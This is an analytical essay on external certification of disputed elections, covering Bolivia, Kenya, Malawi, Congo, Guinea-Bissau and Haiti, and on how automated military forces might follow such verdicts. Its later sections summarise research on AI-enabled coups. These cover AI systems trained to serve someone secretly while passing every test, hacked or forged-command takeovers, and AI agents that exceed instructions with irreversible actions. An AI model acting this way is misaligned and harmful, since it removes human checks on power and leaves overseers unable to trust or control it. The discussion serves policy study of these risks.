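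In 2024 the economists Escobari and Hoover tried a different test, comparing the 2019 vote with the 2016 referendum on term limits, which nobody accused of fraud. Support for Morales rose during the evening in both, but more steeply in 2019. They attributed the difference to fraud, and estimated that it had added 2.88 points to his lead. Without it he would have led by about 7.7 points and faced a run-off. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024) replied in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* that two elections need not follow the same path through the evening. If the gap between town and country widened after 2016, his support would have risen more steeply in 2019 even without fraud. This objection seems right, since the test assumes most of what it needs to prove, that support in an honest 2019 election would have risen as it did in 2016. The three researchers also could not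 reproduce the results, because Escobari and Hoover declined to share their code.

Mebane (2019), a specialist in detecting election fraud, used a statistical model of votes that a party invents from abstentions or steals from its rivals. The model estimated about 22,500 "fraudulent" votes for Morales, too few in Mebane's view to decide the result. But there was little room for error, because Morales cleared the ten-point mark by only 0.57 points, or a little over 30,000 votes.

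The OAS replied that its critics had ignored flawed tally sheets and "hidden servers", according to CEPR, a Washington think tank that commissioned one of the critical studies. The point is fair, because the findings about computers and signatures do not depend on when votes arrived. They show that people could have altered the count and that some forged signatures. However, the auditors explicitly based their doubt about the ten-point lead on statistical projections. Their other evidence shows that the count was insecure but does not establish whether it was false.

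The tally sheets come closest to filling this gap. For the final audit, the OAS examined 4,692 of the sheets most favourable to Morales and found 226 with the same handwriting as another sheet from the same voting centre. CEPR's *Preliminary Analysis of the Findings of the Final Report* objects that the OAS counted all of these as intentional manipulation. Each sheet covers one table of at most 240 voters, so the 226 sheets cover at most about 54,000 votes. Throwing out all of those votes might have brought Morales's lead below ten points. But one person may have filled in the sheets for neighbours who wrote slowly, in which case the votes were real.

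Later evidence has not settled the question. Bolivian prosecutors concluded that technical errors had caused the overnight halt, but they did so after MAS had returned to power. The MAS candidate, Luis Arce, won about 55 per cent in the first round of the new election in October 2020. That result is limited evidence about 2019, because the vote came a year later and with a different candidate. The auditors had good grounds for saying that nobody could trust the 2019 count, but much weaker grounds for saying that Morales had fallen short of the lead he needed to win in the first round. The observers raised the alarm the day after the vote, before anyone had checked how the count worked.

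### Kenya and Malawi: praise, then annulment

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017. Two days later, while results were still arriving, observers from the African Union, the European Union, the Carter Center and other bodies gave broadly positive preliminary assessments of the voting and the counting at polling stations. John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, who co-led the Carter Center's team, urged anyone with a complaint to take it to court. On 11 August the electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by about 54 per cent to 45.

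Odinga went to court, and on 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the election by four votes to two. The judges objected mainly to what happened after the polling stations had finished. The commission had declared a winner before it had received all the polling-station forms, some forms lacked security features, and the commission did not fully obey an order to open its servers. Most of the observers had watched polling stations, where the process had gone well.

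The court did not find that Odinga had won. A Kenyan observer group's estimate for Kenyatta, based on results from a sample of polling stations, was also about 54 per cent. The foreign observers may therefore have been right about the winner but wrong to reassure people about the process. The rerun on 26 October could not settle which candidate had more support, because Odinga boycotted it and Kenyatta took 98 per cent.

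In Malawi, where people voted on 21 May 2019, international observers likewise gave favourable preliminary assessments within two days. On 27 May the electoral commission declared President Peter Mutharika re-elected with 38.6 per cent, ahead of Lazarus Chakwera with 35.4. Officials turned out to have altered many tally sheets, some with correction fluid. Months of protests followed.

On 3 February 2020 five judges annulled the result, citing widespread irregularities, and ruled that a president needs more than half of the votes. The country's highest court upheld the decision in May. Chakwera won the new election on 23 June with nearly 59 per cent, but his running mate was now the candidate who had come third in 2019, so his victory does not show that he had won the 2019 election.

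Malawi's soldiers followed the court's ruling rather than the observers' verdict. They had earlier protected demonstrators, and they drove the judges to court in armoured vehicles to deliver the ruling. Mutharika, who stayed in office until the new election, dismissed the army's commander in March 2020.

Both courts could order officials to hand over documents, which observer missions cannot do. The courts also started later, when there was a complete result to examine. The observers could reasonably answer that a preliminary statement is only preliminary, and that they never claimed to certify anything. But an allegiance rule that treated a favourable observer statement as a certificate would have validated two elections that the countries' own judges then threw out.

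### Congo: three days of doubt

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the evidence against the official result was much stronger than in Bolivia, but outsiders backed down. The country voted on 30 December 2018 to replace Joseph Kabila, who had ruled for almost 18 years. On 10 January the electoral commission gave the opposition leader Félix Tshisekedi 38.5 per cent of the vote, according to Synergia Foundation's *African Union urges DRC*. Another opposition candidate, Martin Fayulu, had 34.7 per cent, and Kabila's chosen successor had 23.8 per cent.

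The Catholic Church had sent tens of thousands of observers to polling stations. Its figures and those of research organisations pointed to a decisive win for Fayulu, according to *AU Pushes DRC to Suspend Election Announcement* (2019). The Financial Times analysed leaked data covering 86 per cent of the votes, in which Fayulu had about 59 per cent and Tshisekedi 19. Fayulu alleged that Tshisekedi had struck a deal with Kabila, and asked the Constitutional Court for a recount.

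On 17 January African heads of state and their representatives met in Addis Ababa under Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, who then chaired the African Union. The African Union's *Communiqué of the High-Level Consultative Meeting of Heads of State and Government* (2019) records that, after hearing from Congo's foreign minister, they concluded there were "serious doubts" about whether the provisional results matched the votes. They asked Congo to hold back the final result and agreed to send a delegation urgently. Associated Press' *African Union urges Congo to suspend final election results* (2019) calls the request a surprise and says the court could have ruled as early as the next day.

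The court confirmed Tshisekedi's victory on the night of 19 January. In its *Communiqué on the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019), issued on 20 January, the African Union Commission "takes note" of the ruling, asks everyone to preserve peace, and postpones the delegation due the next day. The communiqué does not mention the doubts. Fayulu declared himself the country's "only legitimate president", according to The New Times' *AU postpones high-level meet on DR Congo elections, calls for unity*. Tshisekedi took the oath on 24 January and was chairman of the African Union two years later.

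Neither communiqué explains the retreat. Congo's government had ignored the request, and no neighbour threatened to enforce it. Tshisekedi was also an opposition politician, so governments that wanted Kabila to leave could accept the result. The leaders had published no figures on 17 January and had not named Fayulu, so they could drop their doubts without explaining what had happened to the evidence. Choi's certification in Côte d'Ivoire was harder to abandon, because he had named the winner and described how he checked the result.

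An officer in Kinshasa who looked to the African Union for guidance would have learned on Thursday that the announced result was probably false and on Sunday that the organisation had taken note of the result, but would not have learned whom to obey.

### Guinea-Bissau: no count to check

Guinea-Bissau voted on 23 November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main challenger, Fernando Dias, claimed victory. On 26 November, the day before the electoral commission was due to publish results, soldiers took power and detained election officials.

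The African Union's council suspended the country and told the soldiers to let the commission finish the count and announce the result, and to let the winner take office, according to its *Communiqué of the 1315th Meeting (Emergency) of the Peace and Security Council* (2025). The council also asked them to let its observers leave safely. In early December the commission reported that it could not finish, because armed men had seized its computers and tally sheets and destroyed the server that held the results.

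Goodluck Jonathan, a former president of Nigeria who was in the country as an observer, called the takeover a "ceremonial coup", suggesting that Embaló had arranged it to avoid losing. Nobody has proved this. If he was right, it would be an easy way to defeat any outside certifier, because an incumbent who expects to lose does not need to falsify a count or capture a court if friendly soldiers can destroy the records first. The oppositions in Guyana and Venezuela protected themselves by copying the tally sheets at the polling stations and publishing them.

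The missing result is no easier to recover. The postponed elections are now due on 26 November 2028. *Crise politique en Guinée-Bissau* (Bassene, 2026) reports that the chair of the African Union's Commission asked the junta on 1 December to reconsider the delay and agree a timetable with precise deadlines. The request was for a new election, and the demand to finish counting the old one seems to have lapsed.

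### What research on observers can tell a certifier

Systematic studies of observers test whether their assessments match the quality of the election. The political scientist Judith Kelley's *D-Minus Elections* (2009) compared monitors' verdicts with records of irregularities at the same elections and found that irregularities alone did not explain the verdicts. Monitors also protected the interests of the governments or donors behind them, and sometimes endorsed badly flawed elections. These findings matter for a certifier that governments pay for, but they do not give an error rate for naming winners, because a verdict on an election's quality does not establish whether the right person won.

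Even CEPR's *Observing the Observers*, a sharp attack on the OAS's work in Bolivia, accepts that OAS missions are generally fairly impartial and professional. It treats Haiti in 2010 and Bolivia as exceptions.

The African Union's problem may be that it approves elections too readily. On 22 July 2026 its Peace and Security Council adopted a report on the previous six months' elections and congratulated all six countries that had voted. They included Uganda and the Republic of Congo, whose presidents had already been in power for decades. According to Amani Africa's *Monthly Digest on the AUPSC* (2026), much of the text follows an established template. The council did ask for reports from missions before and after elections, which could help correct the habit of leaving once the votes are in. In 2021 a former president of Sierra Leone who had led the African Union's observers in Zambia went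 back to follow up on their recommendations, but such visits never became regular practice.

Suppose, for illustration, that one election result in ten is false, and that a body of observers approves 95 per cent of sound results and 80 per cent of false ones. Out of 1,000 elections, it approves 855 sound results and 80 false ones. An approved result therefore has about an 8.6 per cent chance of being false (80 out of 935), barely below the 10 per cent chance before the observers' verdict. The body also rejects 45 sound results and 20 false ones, so a rejected result has a 31 per cent chance of being false. Approval from such a lenient organisation carries almost no information. Its criticism deserves attention, although a criticised result is still more likely to be sound than false. By this reasoning, the African Union's doubts about Congo were more informative than its congratulations usually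 are.

### The delays in days

| Election | First outside position | Days after the vote | What came later | Days after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, 2019 | OAS observers question the count | 1 | OAS auditors reject the result | 21 |
| Kenya, 2017 | Observers broadly positive | 2 | Supreme Court annuls the election | 24 |
| Malawi, 2019 | Observers broadly positive | 2 | Judges annul the election | 258 |
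| Congo, 2018 | African Union doubts the result | 18 | African Union takes note of the court's ruling | 21 |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Observers' joint statement on the situation | 3 | New election due, with no result from the old one | 1,099 |

The statements that came within two days were the least reliable, and two of them came before there was a national result to assess. The more careful judgments took at least three weeks, except in Côte d'Ivoire, where Choi took five days because UNOCI had prepared its checks before the vote. The OAS auditors began without such preparation eleven days after Bolivia's election, by which time protesters had burned some of the records.

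Three weeks is often too long for an outside verdict. In Congo, Tshisekedi was inaugurated 14 days after the provisional result. In Malawi, Mutharika took the oath on 28 May 2019, the day after the commission declared him the winner. In both countries, a certifier as slow as the OAS auditors would have ruled after the president was sworn in and in command of the army.

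## How could foreign governments exploit an outside certifier?

Observers may have made an honest mistake in Bolivia, but a foreign government with a stake in an election can also push for the verdict it wants. The best-documented example is Haiti's 2010 presidential election. Experts from the OAS advised Haiti to change which candidates went through to the run-off, and the United States pressed Haitian officials to comply. The candidate who gained a place in the run-off through this change became president.

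### Third place becomes second

Haitians voted on 28 November 2010, ten months after an earthquake wrecked the capital. President René Préval could not stand again and backed Jude Célestin, the little-known head of the state road-building agency. Observers reported ballot stuffing and intimidation, and before the polls closed, many of the 19 candidates called for the vote to be cancelled. On 7 December the electoral council, which Préval had appointed, published preliminary results. Mirlande Manigat, a law professor, came first, and Célestin came second, less than one percentage point ahead of Michel Martelly, a popular singer. Only the top two could enter the run-off, and Martelly's supporters rioted for three days. *Haiti's National Elections* (Taft-Morales 2011), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the US embassy said it was concerned that the figures did not match those of Haitian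 and foreign observers.

Préval asked the OAS on 13 December to check the tabulation, and its experts worked in Haiti from 30 December to 9 January. A leaked draft of the OAS's *Expert Verification Mission President Election* (2011) describes their method. Each of the 11,181 polling stations had to send in a tally sheet, its list of voters and other papers. The experts first went through 11 sheets together to agree on what counted as irregular, then examined a random national sample of about 300. Irregularities in the sample became more likely as turnout rose, so the experts reviewed every sheet that showed turnout of at least 50 per cent and at least 150 votes for one candidate, plus all 118 sheets with turnout of 100 per cent or more.

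The OAS reviewers examined 919 sheets, or 8.2 per cent of the total. They rejected a sheet if it lacked the officials' signatures or the list of voters, if the voters' identity numbers were missing or invalid, or if someone had plainly altered the figures. The final report, excerpted in HaitiLibre's *Some key pages from the final report of the OAS* (2011), recommended excluding 234 sheets. Their exclusion put Martelly ahead of Célestin.

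| Share of the vote (%) | Manigat | Célestin | Martelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral council, 7 December | 31.37 | 22.48 | 21.84 |
| After the OAS exclusions | 31.6 | 21.9 | 22.2 |
| Weisbrot and Johnston's estimate, with missing sheets | – | 22.6 | 21.2 |

### Could the experts tell who came second?

The estimate in the last row comes from *OAS Analysis* by Weisbrot and Johnston (2011), the mission's main critics. They worked for CEPR, the think tank that later disputed the OAS's findings on Bolivia. Their first objection is that the experts tested only a small share of the sheets, so many others that would have failed stayed in the count. The mission could reply that it looked where fraud was most likely, but it also threw out sheets with ordinary turnout if they were in the random sample and failed the tests. Similar sheets outside the sample still counted, so which of these sheets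 the experts rejected depended on chance.

The second, more serious objection concerns missing votes. The electoral council had never received, or had set aside, the sheets from 1,326 polling stations. Johnston and Weisbrot (2011), in *Haiti's Fatally Flawed Election*, put these at 12.7 per cent of the vote, or about 156,000 votes. Martelly's new lead was about 3,200, so Célestin would have regained second place if he had led Martelly by just over two points among the missing votes. The critics found that the areas with missing sheets favoured Célestin more than the rest of the country did.

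Their estimate has a weakness too, because it assumes that the missing voters chose as their neighbours did. If someone had stuffed ballot boxes for Célestin in those areas, the fraud would also inflate his estimated vote. The council had set aside some of the sheets because it suspected fraud.

The mission's statistician, Fritz Scheuren, faced both objections at a public meeting in Washington on 9 February 2011. According to CEPR (2011), he acknowledged that the mission had not estimated what the unexamined sheets would show, because of "non-sampling error". CEPR took the term to mean the missing votes and called his statement an admission that the mission had no statistical basis for its advice. That reading is probably wrong, because the leaked draft uses the term for election irregularities. Scheuren more likely meant that the team found so many irregularities in the sample that it switched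 from estimating the result to searching for more of them. This explains the choice of method but does not address the missing votes.

To the mission's credit, it also took its tests mostly from Haitian electoral law, which had no provision for a recount of the ballots. Two people inspected each packet of papers, and others made spot checks. But no candidates' agents or outside observers watched the audit, according to ElectionJudgments, an online database on election disputes.

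The experts had good grounds to call Célestin's second place unreliable, but Martelly's was unreliable too. They ruled out a new election because it would have reopened more contests than the evidence justified. The leaked draft also cited the cost and a further lapse in constitutional government, which are policy reasons with no bearing on who won.

### Visas, aid and a visit from Clinton

The report was legally only advice, and the electoral council had to hear the candidates' challenges and settle the result itself. Préval complained that six of the team's seven outside experts came from the United States, Canada and France, which was not a member of the OAS. All three governments had already objected to the preliminary results.

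The United States then revoked the visas of about two dozen Haitian officials in January, according to Fox News' *US government revokes more visas for Haitians*. A State Department spokesman, quoted in the Boston Haitian Reporter's *US revokes visas to pressure Preval on election*, linked such action to violence and corruption, but stressed that Washington wanted Haiti to accept the OAS advice. The department also warned that it might review aid to Haiti, which was still devastated by the earthquake. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, flew in on 30 January, said that aid would continue and pressed Préval in person to accept the recommendations.

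On 26 January an OAS resolution on Haiti failed to endorse the mission's advice because left-wing Latin American governments resisted, according to a Common Dreams opinion piece, *Haiti's Growing Momentum Towards Democracy* (2011). This had no visible effect on the electoral council, which announced on 3 February that Manigat would face Martelly. The OAS–CARICOM Joint Electoral Observation Mission, which watched the election throughout, recorded that people questioned whether the council had acted properly, since it published the result without a majority of its eight members. The council also gave no vote totals, so nobody could check how it had reached its decision.

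Martelly won the run-off in March with almost 68 per cent of the vote. Maxine Waters, an American congresswoman, said that the United States, Canada and France had used their power to determine the result of the first round. Martelly answered that foreign support had matched what the people wanted, according to the Associated Press's *Foreign Powers Praise Haiti Election Decision* (2011). He may have been right, since the observers' figures and his large run-off victory suggest he was popular. But the run-off was against Manigat, so it cannot show whether he had beaten Célestin in November.

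Later accounts make the outsiders look less neutral. CEPR (2014) reports that Colin Granderson, who led the joint observation mission, confirmed in 2014 that foreign representatives had tried to push Préval out of office on election day. Préval said they had offered him a plane. According to the Canada-Haiti Information Project's *All bets are off as elections begin in Haiti*, Pierre-Louis Opont, the electoral council's director general in 2010, claimed in 2015 that international observers had changed the results. His claim is weaker evidence because he made it after more than four years of silence, while critics were questioning his fitness to run the next election.

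The same observers also clearly helped Haiti. In April 2011 the council's electoral judges reversed the results of 19 legislative races, mostly in favour of Préval's party, without checking the tally sheets or giving reasons. The joint mission reviewed the decisions and recommended a return to the preliminary results. Under Haitian and foreign pressure, the council had the cases judged again using the tally sheets. Foreign pressure succeeded in both disputes, but in the second it made the judges look at the evidence.

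### Staff, money, votes and neighbours

A foreign government could influence a verdict through the experts who write it. The OAS Secretariat chose the experts for Haiti in consultation with CARICOM, the Caribbean bloc, so the governments on the Permanent Council never voted on the team. Four of the nine members came from the United States, two from France, and one each from Canada, Jamaica and Chile, according to HaitiLibre's *Who were the experts of the OAS mission?* (2011). Nobody has shown that any of them took instructions, but they had to choose which tally sheets to examine and which remedies to rule out, and a team from other countries might have chosen differently.

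Funding can also give a foreign government influence over a certifier. The United States is due to pay about half of the OAS's regular budget. In June 2025 Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told the organisation's General Assembly that the United States was reviewing its membership, and complained that the OAS had done too little about Venezuela's stolen election. But the United States does not always get the decisions it wants. In 2005 the members elected José Miguel Insulza as Secretary General after two candidates it preferred had dropped out, and in 2011 they declined to endorse the advice on Haiti.

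The African Union depends on outsiders even more. Its members pay roughly a third of its budget, and foreign partners, above all the European Union, pay most of the rest. In 2016 African leaders agreed on a levy of 0.2 per cent on imports to end this dependence, but many governments have not collected it. Foreign money mainly funds programmes and peace operations, so a donor could not easily buy a suspension, but it could more easily decide whether the organisation can afford a large observation mission or a proper check of the count.

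Votes are open to pressure because a few governments can decide the outcome. At an OAS meeting in Cancún in June 2017, a resolution critical of President Maduro won 20 votes, three short of the 23 it needed. Most of the states that abstained or voted against it had bought Venezuelan oil on easy credit. Jamaica and Guyana had bought it too and voted in favour, so the oil did not decide every vote, but swaying three governments would have been enough to block the resolution.

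In West Africa the strongest pressure comes from inside the region. Nigeria has more than half of ECOWAS's population and by far its largest army, and the bloc has its headquarters in Nigeria's capital. After Niger's coup in 2023, Nigeria cut off the electricity it sold to its neighbour, a penalty no other member could have imposed. Nigeria can also hold ECOWAS back. Nigerian senators urged their president to look for alternatives to invading Niger, and without Nigerian troops ECOWAS's threat of force meant little. If ECOWAS certified elections, its members would find it very hard to enforce a verdict in Nigeria, or to issue one elsewhere that Nigeria opposed.

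A powerful state can also bypass the organisation and pressure the national officials who declare the result. In December 2025 the United States revoked the visas of senior Honduran election officials, whom it accused of impeding the count and "undermin[ing] democracy in Honduras" (JURIST's *US State Department revokes visas of Honduran election officials over disputed election* (2025)). President Trump had endorsed one of the candidates shortly before the vote. The visa restrictions over Guyana in 2020 supported a result that a public recount had established, but a visa ban puts the same pressure on officials when the evidence for a result is weak.

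### A verdict that commands an army

Foreign governments have usually had to work hard to change who rules a country. In 1994, the United States threatened to invade Haiti and then sent some 20,000 troops to return its elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, to office after a coup. Aristide then disbanded the army, so there was none to win over in 2011, but the United States still needed weeks of pressure on the president and the electoral council. Each of those officials could have refused, and the public could see the pressure being applied.

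An automated force that takes its orders from whomever the certifier names would make much of this effort unnecessary. Suppose a foreign government values a friendly ruler at 100 and expects a false verdict to sway a human army one time in ten. It would pay up to 10 to corrupt the certifier. If an automated force always obeys the verdict, the government would pay up to 100. If ten countries rely on the same certifier, a government that captured it could profit in all ten.

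If automated forces obeyed an outside certifier, foreign governments could change who controls a country by winning a diplomatic vote, without invading. In 2019 the OAS voted to seat Juan Guaidó's representative, which gave Guaidó a voice abroad but no control of Venezuela's soldiers. If an automated army had treated that vote as a ruling on who governed Venezuela, 18 ambassadors in Washington would have put him in command.

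Protecting an incumbent would usually take fewer votes than replacing him. The African Union's Peace and Security Council needs a two-thirds majority to suspend a government, so six of its 15 members can block a suspension, or four if only ten attend. An automated force that obeyed the sitting president until the council decided otherwise would keep obeying a defeated president as long as he or a foreign ally could hold those votes.

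A foreign government that forged the certifier's verdict would not need any votes. If the force cannot tell a genuine verdict from a false one, anyone who can send a message in the certifier's name can change the army's commander. International organisations are tempting targets for this. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. Chinese and African Union officials denied it. A spy who could send an organisation's messages as well as read them could control an automated army that trusts it.

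### Presidents who escape judgment

A certifier can also fail because its member governments do not want it to work. African presidents have often protected one another, and a defeated president would ask a body that certified elections for the same protection. Member governments can even act together to shut the body down. Southern Africa's leaders suspended a regional tribunal in 2010 after it ruled against Zimbabwe's seizures of white-owned farms, and in 2012 they agreed that it should no longer hear cases from individuals.

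A single government can withdraw from the regional body. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS while the bloc was pressing their juntas to restore civilian rule. Nicaragua announced in November 2021 that it would leave the OAS, a week after the General Assembly declared that its presidential election lacked democratic legitimacy. Its membership ended two years later. Sometimes a government withdraws only from the part it objects to. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire all remain in the African Union, but each has withdrawn the declaration that let its citizens bring cases against it directly in the African human rights court.

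Notice periods do little to prevent this. The African Union and ECOWAS ask for one year's notice and the OAS for two, while presidents usually serve four years or more. A president who plans to ignore the next election can give notice soon after winning and leave before the vote. Venezuela's government considered the country to have been outside the OAS for more than five years when it announced a false election result in 2024.

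A country could program its automated force to keep following the certifier even after the government leaves the organisation. To escape the certifier's rulings, the president would then have to change the allegiance rule as well. He might manage that if he controlled parliament and the engineers, but it would be harder to pass off as a foreign-policy decision than leaving the organisation. The certifier would also have to be willing to judge elections in a former member state that would probably not let its observers in.

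### Non-intervention and self-government

International law protects a country's right to choose its own rulers. The OAS's founding charter forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs "for any reason whatever" or to use economic or political coercion to force another state's will. The opening lines of the OAS's Democratic Charter repeat the commitment to non-intervention. African governments long held to the same principle, but according to Omorogbe they made an exception for coups because they had come to see coups as a threat to public order and economic development.

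The rule against intervention leaves foreign governments a lot of room to apply pressure. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States and held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system. The court found that arming rebels was coercion, but it did not regard cutting off aid and trade as a breach of the customary rule. By that standard, revoking visas and hinting at an aid review in Haiti were probably lawful, although a strict reading of the OAS charter could condemn them. A foreign government could therefore press a certifier or its officials hard and still plausibly claim to have respected the law.

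The democratic objection goes further than the legal one. Citizens can vote out a government, and through it change a bad court or commission, but Haitians had no vote on who worked for the OAS and no way to appeal its report. They would have had the same complaint even if the experts had been right about Martelly. An automated force that obeyed the outside verdict directly would leave Haitians with even less control, because no Haitian official would need to agree. In 2011, Haitian officials at least made the final decision, however reluctantly.

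This objection is strongest where domestic institutions work. In Kenya and Malawi, national judges annulled elections that foreign observers had praised, and an outside certifier that relied on those observers would have overruled judges who had assessed the elections better. But in Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, the highest court declared the losing president the winner, and obeying it did not serve self-government. A president may control a national court or election commission by appointing a few of its members, but he cannot appoint the judges of a regional court in the same way or choose the ambassadors of 30 other states.

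Haiti shows a limit to this defence of outside bodies. The OAS had more than 30 members, but a small team wrote the advice and one powerful member enforced it. The wider membership did not endorse the advice, but that did not change the outcome. Having many members protects a certifier only if they control its staff and its verdict, and it protects the certifier less when the same few states pay for the work.

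### Consent before the crisis

Consent answers much of the non-intervention objection, since a state that has agreed to an outside verdict cannot easily call it interference. Préval consented in December 2010, when his government agreed terms with the OAS, but this was after the riots, when he needed foreign aid and could see who stood to gain. The draft terms asked the mission to assess the count and to raise Haitians' confidence in the final outcome. The second task gave the experts a reason to find an answer that would calm the unrest.

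A treaty signed years before an election is fairer, because neither side knows which of them will need it. Guyana had accepted the Caribbean Court of Justice as its final court long before 2020, so Granger could not claim that foreigners had invented the procedure to remove him. Ivorian leaders likewise invited the UN in 2005 to help with elections that were held in 2010. Gbagbo still rejected the UN's verdict, but his earlier agreement made it much harder to find governments that would defend him.

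A ruler who controls parliament could consent in advance to verdicts from an organisation whose members are his allies, then use those verdicts to keep his army obedient. Requiring a referendum, or a parliamentary majority large enough to need opposition votes, would make that harder. The country must also be able to withdraw, or its voters would permanently give up the right to decide whom their army obeys. If withdrawal took effect only after the next presidential election and the end of any dispute over its result, a president could not use it to escape a verdict on his own defeat.

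## How could an automated force use an outside verdict?

A country that has agreed to accept an outside verdict still has to decide how its automated forces should respond to one. They could switch commanders immediately, refuse certain orders, or pass the verdict to an officer. The choice depends on what the country fears most, and the main fear about automated forces is that they would let one person take power without anyone's help.

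### A coup without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, which researches advanced AI, argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If machines that obey one person replaced enough of these people, that person would no longer need anybody's agreement. He would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategic planning, which the report considered far beyond the systems that existed in April 2025.

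Military AI could help someone seize power in four ways. A head of state could insist that the machines put his orders first. A developer could train them to serve him secretly, so that they pass every test until he needs them. An attacker could hack many machines at once, which is easier if they share software. Someone with far better AI than everybody else could build a new force before the government noticed. An allegiance rule helps against a head of state who demands obedience, but it does nothing about secret loyalties, hacking or a private army, because those machines would not follow it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI systems that companies use internally, argues that governments have little oversight of such systems, so a small group could prepare a coup quickly and in secret.

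The argument assumes that soldiers' refusal is a real check on rulers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, in which several commanders refused orders. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto (2025) argues that the American military should be the final check on a president who uses it for criminal or authoritarian ends, now that the Supreme Court has given presidents broad immunity from prosecution.

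Disputed elections give less reason for confidence in human officers. In Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, most officers stayed with a president who had lost, though they could have refused. Machines with a sound rule for deciding whom to obey might have done better, but a bad rule, or one controlled by an interested party, would mislead all of them at once.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without anyone plotting it. States have served their citizens partly because they depend on their labour, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether voters had a say. An outside verdict could still identify the winner of an election in such a country, but it could not give the winner a reason to listen to voters afterwards.

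### What the proposed remedies leave open

One remedy is to build machines that put the law above their commander. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reviews a proposal for AI systems that pursue their principal's interests only within the law and refuse unlawful instructions, unlike "AI henchmen", which serve their principal even when that means breaking the law. The paper objects that designers cannot write lawfulness into a system trained by deep learning as they would write a rule into ordinary software.

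Both claimants in a disputed election say the law is on their side, so even a machine that reliably followed the law would need information beyond the law to identify the winner. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists choices that designers of law-following systems have to make, including which country's law applies, who decides that, and how to interpret the law. For a national army, the country is obvious, and the harder choice is whose word to accept on who won.

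Forethought's coup report considers having a committee interpret the rules, with machines trained to predict and follow its judgments, but warns that full deference would let the committee itself stage a coup. Courts do not have that power today, because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed to run the government. The report suggests that machines might instead predict what the committee would say if it acted in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define and does not resolve the problem. The warning about full deference applies just as much to an external certifier.

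The report's other main remedy is to divide control of the machines. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general could use a large force only by persuading human subordinates. Alternatively, an order to a large group could require several people's approval, and a court could veto it. Further suggestions are to buy from several suppliers, fit hard-coded off-switches, and perhaps forbid autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens. These measures would make it matter less who is president, but the officers and approvers would still need to know whose orders and appointments are valid.

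AI companies have written some limits of their own. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that the document covers the company's general models, and that Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

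Governments may not want outsiders to have any such influence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which doesn't settle a dispute over who was properly designated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The memorandum does not mention regional organisations, but a government with these priorities is unlikely to let one choose its army's commander.

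The coup report gives foreigners only a small role in its remedies. It recommends that allied nations help oversee any single national AI project, and that trusted foreign governments and international organisations share access to some AI capabilities. There seems to be no published proposal to make an automated force follow a regional organisation's verdict on who governs, although this literature is young and one may exist. The five designs below are therefore a thought experiment, and nobody cited here has proposed or endorsed them.

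### Five designs and one default

Suppose that a country has an electoral commission, a highest court and, by treaty, one external certifier. Two candidates stand for president, and the machines have one of these allegiance rules:

- The transfer rule: the machines obey whomever the certifier names.
- The shield rule: they follow the country's own institutions, but will not use force against the person the certifier names.
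- The tie-break rule: they follow the commission and the court, and turn to the certifier only if those two disagree.
- The voting rule: they obey whoever has the support of two of the three bodies.
- The advisory rule: they obey human commanders, who receive the certifier's verdict and decide what to do about it.

Under every rule, the sitting president stays in command until his term ends. The law has to fix that date before the vote so that parliament can't extend the term afterward, as the Gambian parliament did the day before Jammeh's expired.

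Drafters also have to decide what the machines do if the incumbent's term ends before the rule has produced an answer. Obeying the incumbent would reward him for delay, so the safer choice is a hold, in which the machines defend the borders and carry on routine work but refuse any order to use force inside the country. Rebels might exploit a hold, and the government would need human police and soldiers to keep order. Forethought's suggested ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens would leave that work to humans anyway.

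All five designs assume that the machines follow the rule, but AI systems do not yet reliably stay within their authorised scope. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions.

### A verdict that transfers command

The transfer rule keeps a captured court or commission from deciding the winner, which would have mattered in Abidjan. But a wrong outside verdict takes effect at once. Requiring the verdict a week or two before the handover would leave time to correct a mistake.

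Using an outside verdict is difficult when the handover is quick, as in Malawi, where the president took his oath a day after the result. Under the transfer rule, the machines are on hold when a late verdict arrives.

If the certifier issues no verdict, the hold continues, and even an honest winner cannot use the automated force. The certifier would therefore have to rule on every election, including those that nobody disputes. A hostile neighbour that could not obtain a false verdict might still gather enough votes to block any verdict, and so keep the country's automated force from acting at home.

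Organisations can also contradict each other, as Sudan's differing status in the African Union and IGAD suggests. If the machines accepted statements from either organisation, each claimant would cite whichever statement favoured them. The treaty therefore has to name a single certifier, which means a rival organisation's statement would have no effect on the machines even if it were correct.

Forgery is most dangerous under this rule, since a convincing false verdict would change the commander.

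### A verdict that only blocks force

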